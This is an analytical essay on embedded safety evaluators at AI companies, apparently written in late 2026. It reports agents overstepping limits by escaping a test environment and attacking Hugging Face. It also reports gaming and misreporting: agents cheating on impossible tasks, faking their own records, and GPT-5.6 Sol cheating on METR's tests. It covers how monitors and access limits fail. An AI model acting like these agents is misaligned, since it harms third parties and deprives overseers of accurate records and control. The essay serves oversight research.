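Charnock and colleagues warn that the figures a company provides for how often its monitoring catches bad behaviour may come from tests that used weak attacks or skipped part of the system. The strongest argument for placing an observer inside the company is that finding out how well the monitoring works requires someone to test the running system, with enough knowledge of the company's infrastructure to know where to look.

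The researcher needed access more than they needed to be on site. Charnock and colleagues say that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, as some employees do. They prefer to have evaluators on site, partly because it is easier to talk to staff there and partly because the company can control the equipment. Remote testing often means sending credentials for sensitive systems over the internet, so a weakness in the evaluator's security puts the company at risk.

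METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) published a summary of its strict rules for unreleased models the day after the assessment period began. Only the researchers directly involved may know about such a model, and they refer to it by codename.

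A company might accept those precautions from METR but not from a rival state, whose security services would want to read whatever its observer brought home. Raw chains of thought would be especially awkward to share, because a competitor could use them to train its own models.

### What neither method could check

Neither method could show that a company's answers were complete. METR could ask about incidents a company had reported, but it couldn't know whether there were others. It could measure a model's abilities, but it had to take the company's word that it had no more capable model.

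One person working inside a company for three weeks on a narrow task couldn't rule out unreported incidents either. Asking all four companies the same questions gives a rough check. If three report dozens of incidents and the fourth reports none, the fourth may have better-behaved models, but it may also not be looking for incidents or not disclosing them.

A company can answer a questionnaire honestly and still omit problems it hasn't noticed. Anthropic, for example, later reported that its models had caused security incidents during its own testing that at first went undetected. A rogue deployment is an extreme case, because by definition no human knows about it, so it can't appear in the company's answers. METR found that a large rogue deployment couldn't survive an active investigation, but this is reassuring only if the company investigates.

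METR took notable absences of evidence into account when judging both what agents could do and what they were inclined to do. For example, it considered the lack of any known case of an agent making a serious attempt to gain power in real use. That lack is informative only if METR would have heard about such a case. METR would probably hear about incidents that the public can see, but whether it hears about incidents inside a company depends on what the company notices and chooses to pass on.

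Even complete and sincere answers can be weak evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey of how its models were being used internally. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the questions' wording and lack of detail, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate estimates from such surveys. A resident who only asked the same staff the same questions would have had the same problem.

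Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make claims about risk in a standard form that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether a model scores well on an alignment test because training taught it to game the test. More access alone would not fix either problem.

### More access, more redaction

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

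Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to AP (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

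METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it, but outside experts who might interpret it differently can't see it.

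In the spring, METR had reported that, apart from a few cases it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The most likely reason for the change is that the reports had different subjects. The spring report was mainly about whether agents were under control, while the November one was about how fast a company was improving its models and how it was doing so, information that competitors would value.

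Redaction protects Anthropic because METR's researchers keep what they saw to themselves. An observer working for a rival government would report it, so the host would have to withhold the evidence from the observer. That could include most of the evidence METR found useful on the pace of research.

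## Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about four months after METR finished questioning the four companies, OpenAI models got out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI made this public on 21 July. Eight days later it agreed to let outsiders investigate on its premises.

METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and contracted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI under control. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

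OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and how well the company had handled the incident.

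### Finding out what was missing

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. A transcript records what one agent did, including its raw chain of thought. They asked for more and got about 200, plus a copy of the messages agents had left each other on an internal service that OpenAI hadn't intended for messaging. The copy had 1.2 million entries and arrived late on the last day of the July visit. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was.

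On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI said it would take too long to assemble, but invited them back on 5 August to ask about the data they already had. They then learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. Such a search finds the agents most obviously involved in the attack and can miss others.

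The investigators used the messages to measure how much of the activity was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and they found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then did the same for about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

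OpenAI then collected a fuller set of transcripts and invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August. A simple search for agents that had used the main message area produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300 after accounting for overlaps. The investigators drew another 100 random messages and traced 99 to an agent in the set. If agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages, at least 99 of 100 would trace to the set only about 4% of the time.

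Like the list that left out run D, the earlier transcripts were genuine but incomplete. The investigators could detect the gap because they had two records of the same events, and someone who wants to hide an item has to remove it from both.

But both records came from OpenAI. It copied the messages on 20 July, and by then agents had gained enough control of its systems that they could perhaps have altered some of the messages. METR thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out. The check also didn't cover anything before 7 July. METR saw only one transcript from before then, and relied on OpenAI's statement that it was missing no critical steps.

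### AI agents as readers

Three people could not have read all this. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A transcript of 4 million tokens, or about 3 million words, would take one person about 200 hours to read without a break. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 130 working years.

The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, do most of the reading. The agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, then rated and wrote up what they found. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to follow and often buried the important findings. The investigators checked samples by hand, but say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

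The agents made mistakes that took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some agents had faked parts of their own records. In mid-August, a search aimed at tampering found faked records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All looked like small tests, but the investigators know the search missed some cases, and better fakes would have been harder to find.

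The results also depended on how the investigators worded the search. With strict wording, they found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while some looser wordings had given a figure of around 50%.

METR also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the incident sound too serious.

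GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying about the transcripts, but isn't confident it would have noticed if the model had lied. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

An observer from a rival state would have just as much to read and probably worse options for a model to help read it. They would have little reason to trust the host's own model, and the host is unlikely to let a foreign model read its raw chains of thought.

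### What METR concluded, and how firmly

METR is most confident about the outline of the incident. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other were in contact, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR is less sure about the motive. The test's designers had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to cheat. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. AI readers classified 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour as interested in the scoring program, but the investigators didn't have time to check those classifications carefully.

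The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did. The searches found frequent reasoning about getting past automated security checks and very little about hiding from people, though METR says the searches could have missed a few more serious cases.

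Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that something outside the agents shut them down, but doesn't know what.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR could say whether the cuts mattered. The investigators' private report had over 100 excerpts from raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

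METR also admits it worried that a bad experience would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but a government observer with access under a treaty might have less reason to worry about displeasing the host.

### What the investigators gained by being there

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and how the company had built the datasets. OpenAI often met their requests within days. It also raised their limit for processing text from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

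Return visits let the investigators correct mistakes that would have remained after a single delivery of files. For example, the word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the investigators thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. In mid-August they learned that it was a name used by agents, one of which had handed out work to hundreds of others.

They couldn't look things up when they were off site. While writing the report, they wanted to include the case of an agent that had agreed to a risky experiment for the benefit of the other agents, but they could no longer confirm that it had gone through with the experiment.

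The investigators never got to use the internal model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but couldn't run it again to see whether it would repeat the attack or what would have stopped it.

The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure data themselves and had to ask for extracts. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and none gave the time of each action. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and OpenAI looked up 20 exact times so that they could test the method. Someone with the original logs might not have needed to estimate the times.

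### Could a test of the finished model have caught it?

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this, because it was already working to place its own staff inside AI companies when it made the argument. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that six of them would spend four months at OpenAI.

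Still, the facts mostly support Apollo. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage, so it would never have reached a pre-release test. GPT-5.6 Sol did reach one, and Apollo was one of the testers. Apollo says on its *Scheming research* page that it found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. That finding could be correct. In July GPT-5.6 Sol was running with reduced safeguards, alongside a great many agents that had found a way to cooperate, and outside testers receive a model without those conditions.

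One of Apollo's general objections to final tests, that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is in a test, doesn't apply here. These agents knew they were in a test, and the purpose of the attack was to cheat on it.

An outside tester could in principle have recreated the conditions, with thousands of agents, impossible tasks and a shared service through which the agents could communicate. But the tester would have needed to know how OpenAI's test environment worked, which would practically have made them an embedded evaluator. The test would also have been risky, since, as *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) points out, this breach happened during safety testing.

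### Would a resident have seen it coming?

Apollo's argument shows that somebody needs to look earlier, but it doesn't show whether a resident observer would have noticed anything. The best evidence on that is OpenAI's technical report, which lists the warnings the company had.

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in the same kind of test that later led to the attack. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity took down an internal service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed that vulnerability and resumed the tests on 7 July.

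OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in with its agents until 20 July. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among the main findings.

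A resident who could read internal incident reports would have had about six weeks' notice that agents were getting around their restrictions. OpenAI's staff had the same notice and still resumed the tests. A resident might have done better by comparing what different teams had seen. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July, although one team had seen such messages in May and the responders had seen them in June. Someone who knew about both sightings, and had no stake in finishing the tests, might have objected to restarting them but would have had no power to prevent it.

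This is easier to say now that everyone knows which alerts mattered. Before 7 July, a resident could reasonably have predicted that agents would escape again, but probably not that hundreds of them would attack another company together. Cotra, who had been thinking about such risks for years, titled her reflections *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

All of these dates also come from OpenAI. METR's investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. The report's accuracy, the events in May and the company's response were all outside the scope of their investigation. A host that lets a resident examine an incident can still keep them from investigating who knew about it beforehand.

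A resident would probably have noticed nothing during the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and the ones involved in the attack left their messages in an obscure part of an internal service. Employees with far better access didn't notice until an alert on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

Monitoring software had a better chance of catching the incident, because the agents wrote down what they were doing in their chains of thought. OpenAI says the guardrails it uses on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but it wasn't using them in these tests. A resident could have asked in June which of the company's agents were unmonitored.

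## What OpenAI let four outside evaluators see, from November 2026

METR's investigators went into OpenAI in the summer because something had gone wrong. In November the company agreed to let four outside groups examine more ordinary matters, mainly the tests it runs on its models and how it trains them. A company can share a test result, which is just a number, and still withhold everything an observer needs to interpret it.

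### What has to come with a score

METR ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it put code in its interim submissions to reveal details of the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

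The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Leaving the attempts out meant METR had no data for several of the informative long tasks. The top of the resulting range is more than five years of full-time work.

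METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model was not far ahead of other leading models.

OpenAI accepts much of this in principle. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites GPT-5.4, an earlier model whose time horizon was first estimated at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes were cheating. OpenAI wants evaluators to publish, along with a score, the claim they are testing, the kind of tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods they used to get the model's best performance, and their checks for cheating and other distortions.

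The budget matters because models usually do better with a larger one. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the limit in a hacking test from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the higher limit. The software around the model matters too. GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking tasks when that software condenses earlier work so the model doesn't lose track of it.

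This gives a host an easy way to mislead with honest numbers. A company bound by a treaty limit on hacking ability would want low scores, and it could get them by testing with a small budget and basic software. An observer would need to see the settings, and preferably run the test again with a bigger budget. A low success rate isn't always reassuring either. If a model breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs $20, an attacker would pay $400 on average for one success. (These numbers are invented.)

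A score also applies only to one version of the model with one set of safeguards. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, it found one jailbreak that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute couldn't verify the final configuration of the safeguards. The version it tested may therefore have differed from the one OpenAI released.

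An observer who reads a model's reasoning may find a good score less reassuring. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples.

### Tests that nobody reports

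A host can also run a test several times and report only the result it likes best. Suppose a model can solve half of a large collection of tasks, and the host tests it on 20 of them. The model has about a 13% chance of solving seven or fewer. If the host runs five such tests with different tasks and reports only the lowest score, the chance of reporting seven or fewer rises to 51%. The reported score would be genuine, but it would make the model look weaker than it is.

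An observer therefore needs a list of every evaluation the company ran, including abandoned ones. The company could leave some out, as it left run D off its list of training runs in the earlier example. The compute log could help reveal omissions, because every test uses chips, but a small test could easily be missed among engineers' daily experiments. A resident who can see the testing software's job history would have a better chance of finding it.

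The selection can also happen without any intent to deceive. In June, METR was somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and because OpenAI had caught incidents in internal use through its monitoring and reported them to METR. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

METR's report came out on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI didn't notice until it was over. METR had heard only about incidents that OpenAI had caught. It had warned that future models might learn to evade monitoring, and that checking for this requires deep access to internal systems.

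METR did the June work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that METR didn't change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

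### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to pace their development of the most advanced models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

OpenAI then published its plans for this work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they centre on the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case consists of safety claims, specific assertions that assessors can test against evidence. OpenAI wanted assessors to judge whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether its training methods reward deception or cheating.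 Companies would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could ask for redactions.

The White House also agreed an accord in September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. It had no deadlines until early December. According to Stan, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

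A company could meet the accord by hiring an auditor who only reads documents in the auditor's own offices, which would fall far short of the embedded evaluators Amodei and Altman promised. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausibly true, but he notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and he worries that the company is backing away from it. He also credits OpenAI for signing the agreements voluntarily.

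Anthropic moved faster, and METR's report on AI research at the company came out in early November, with the heavy redactions described earlier. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report still raised concern about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

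### Four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the four groups. Each has a different task.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI agreed to open |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control over them, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; training data and records; test results; monitoring systems; some researchers |
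| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings |

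Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, planned to start six weeks on site in early December. Outside testers used to get much less access. In late 2025, OpenAI described a system in which outside teams applied their own methods to models before release, sometimes to early checkpoints.

METR has deep access to one training run, within which it can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI chose the run, but it had little room to pick a flattering one if the run really is "the largest so far". METR would need something like the compute log to confirm that. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second project, a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

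Goodfire is the least independent of the four. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in making improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may be very useful to OpenAI for debugging, but it's doubtful that it could meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition of having no other significant business with the company.

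### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published account of the terms. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce may run some of its own tests on the available models.

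OpenAI chose which tests Transluce will review, so Transluce could find all of them sound and still not know about a failed test that was left out. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also have a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, some of which may point to tests that nobody mentioned.

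OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce has access to at least one but can't publish any results about it, so the public will read only about released models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an internal-only model. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model this winter, it couldn't publish the finding.

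Transluce could take the finding to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after trying OpenAI's staff and executives. This is a safeguard if the committee is willing to overrule management. But the committee belongs to OpenAI, and the published terms don't require it to act on what it receives.

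A foreign government would probably not accept a final decision by the other side's committee. Otherwise, Transluce's terms are a fairly good guide to what a state's observer could expect from a cautious host: approved individuals, selected models and a right to ask. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, so the terms may improve.

### Talking to employees

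Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx argues that employees point out what an outsider has missed. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where much of the company's daily discussion happens.

OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo can talk to, though it says assessors can ask to speak to others. If someone who isn't on the list approaches an Apollo evaluator, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, which an employee worried about management would presumably not want.

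Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

There is a good argument for the attestation rule, since an engineer may be wrong about another team's work and a remark over lunch is poor evidence for a public report. But to get an attestation, Apollo must tell OpenAI what it heard, and on a small team OpenAI could probably guess who said it. The rule would hardly matter for a government's observer, who would report home in private. The host's main protection would then be the approved list, which it would probably keep short.

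Employees also had a recent reason to be careful. News emerged in early October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

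OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. In its statement to Forlini's magazine, *Fortune*, OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct without giving details and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the attack. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it.

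In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

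Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't discuss, and the three have an interest in their own version. But the effect on an observer doesn't depend much on who is right. The three wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. An employee who has seen METR's contact person escorted out may well decide to say less to the next evaluator.

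### The dispute with Apollo

Apollo's dispute with OpenAI became public in early December, less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the full scope of the assessment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, calling this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were still under way.

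The two statements are less contradictory than they sound. Chen complains about "initial" access, and in Faisal's account he doesn't say how much of the training that covers. OpenAI had announced a two-stage assessment, so it may have meant the narrow slice as a beginning, whereas Meinke describes it as all the access. Only the detailed terms or what happens in the next few weeks can settle which it is, and the talks were continuing as of 5 December.

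Apollo had earlier described the terms as below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale thinks the access offered is too limited to test the claims Apollo is supposed to assess.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. These claims explain why the scope matters so much. Here "subversion" means an attempt by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors.

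1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests give no sign that the model is inclined to it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about it, somebody would detect that.

To check claim 1, an evaluator needs the tasks, grading and rewards from training. Claim 2 requires the model itself, preferably at several checkpoints. Claim 3 requires records of what the company's agents did and a list of the places where nobody was recording. Claim 4 requires the monitoring software, so that the evaluator can plant examples and see whether it catches them.

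Claims 1 and 3 are about everything that happened, so they are easy to disprove and hard to confirm. A single reward for deception in the slice of training that Apollo sees would refute claim 1. If Apollo finds none, it has learned only about that slice, and OpenAI could have unknowingly left such rewards in a part Apollo didn't see.

Reading a random sample of transcripts helps, but it can still miss many attempts at subversion. If evaluators read 3,000 transcripts drawn at random from all internal use and found no attempts, they could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000, by the same arithmetic as for re-running segments of a training run. But if the company's agents ran a hypothetical 10 million sessions in the period, there could still have been nearly 10,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that the evaluators recognise every attempt they read and that the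 sample is drawn from all internal use. The second assumption fails if the host supplies only part of one model's records.

### What the designers of embedded assessments wanted

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessments should focus on the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove in public. Apollo said embedding could fail if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The December dispute is about access.

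The agreement did include one of Apollo Research's demands, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can describe how the cuts affect its conclusions. The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo complained while the assessment was under way. An evaluator that feared losing future invitations might have kept quiet, as METR admitted it was sometimes tempted to do in the summer.

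OpenAI has started roughly where Charnock and colleagues would, with its internal agents and alignment. But they would make a company justify each refusal. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI can decline without giving a reason, and Transluce has to explain what difference the refusal made. Access to staff and ordinary internal messages falls furthest short of the employee-like standard.

OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is reasonable for a first attempt. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions, which should make it easier to compare OpenAI's terms with the next company's.

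### What the law can demand

All of this is voluntary, and current law covers only some of it. American state laws mostly require companies to write documents and file reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to let any take part.

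New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, though the developer still hires the auditor.

The companies write much of the standard themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its procedures for handling risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and OpenAI uses it to comply with California's SB 53. The state can hold OpenAI to those procedures, but that is different from sending someone to find out what they miss. The law also lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

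The European Union has the strongest right of access. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has received aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate serious risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

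The Act applies to models on the European market, though, and largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market. It probably doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Article 92 also concerns technical access and doesn't mention interviewing staff or working in the company's offices.

| What an observer might ask for | Can the host refuse? |
|---|---|
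| Summary of risk tests on a released model | No, California requires publication |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Not to California, nor to New York from 2027 |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Not to California, but the public has no right to it |
| Use of a released model, and its source code | Not to the European Commission, if the model is on sale in the EU |
| Raw transcripts and earlier checkpoints | Usually, though the Commission could ask for some as evidence of compliance |
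| A list of every test the company ran | Usually, with the same exception |
| Use of an internal-only model | Yes |
| Private conversations with staff, and their messages | Yes |
| A desk at the company | Yes |

These answers leave aside courts and criminal investigators, who can obtain much more once they have a case. They also assume that the person asking works for the authority in question. An observer from a rival state has no rights under any of these laws and would depend entirely on what their government had negotiated. An allied observer is slightly better placed, because the European Commission is also foreign to OpenAI, and a European expert could already test an American model under a legally binding request. The expert would probably do so from Europe, through an interface, without meeting the people who trained the model.

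## Research priorities and OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

AI companies rarely say anything about their research priorities that an outsider could check. OpenAI did in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

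The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

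### What OpenAI promised

Giving the Superalignment team too little compute didn't by itself break OpenAI's pledge, though many people took the pledge as a promise to the team. OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. The pledge also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, and OpenAI gave no figure for that.

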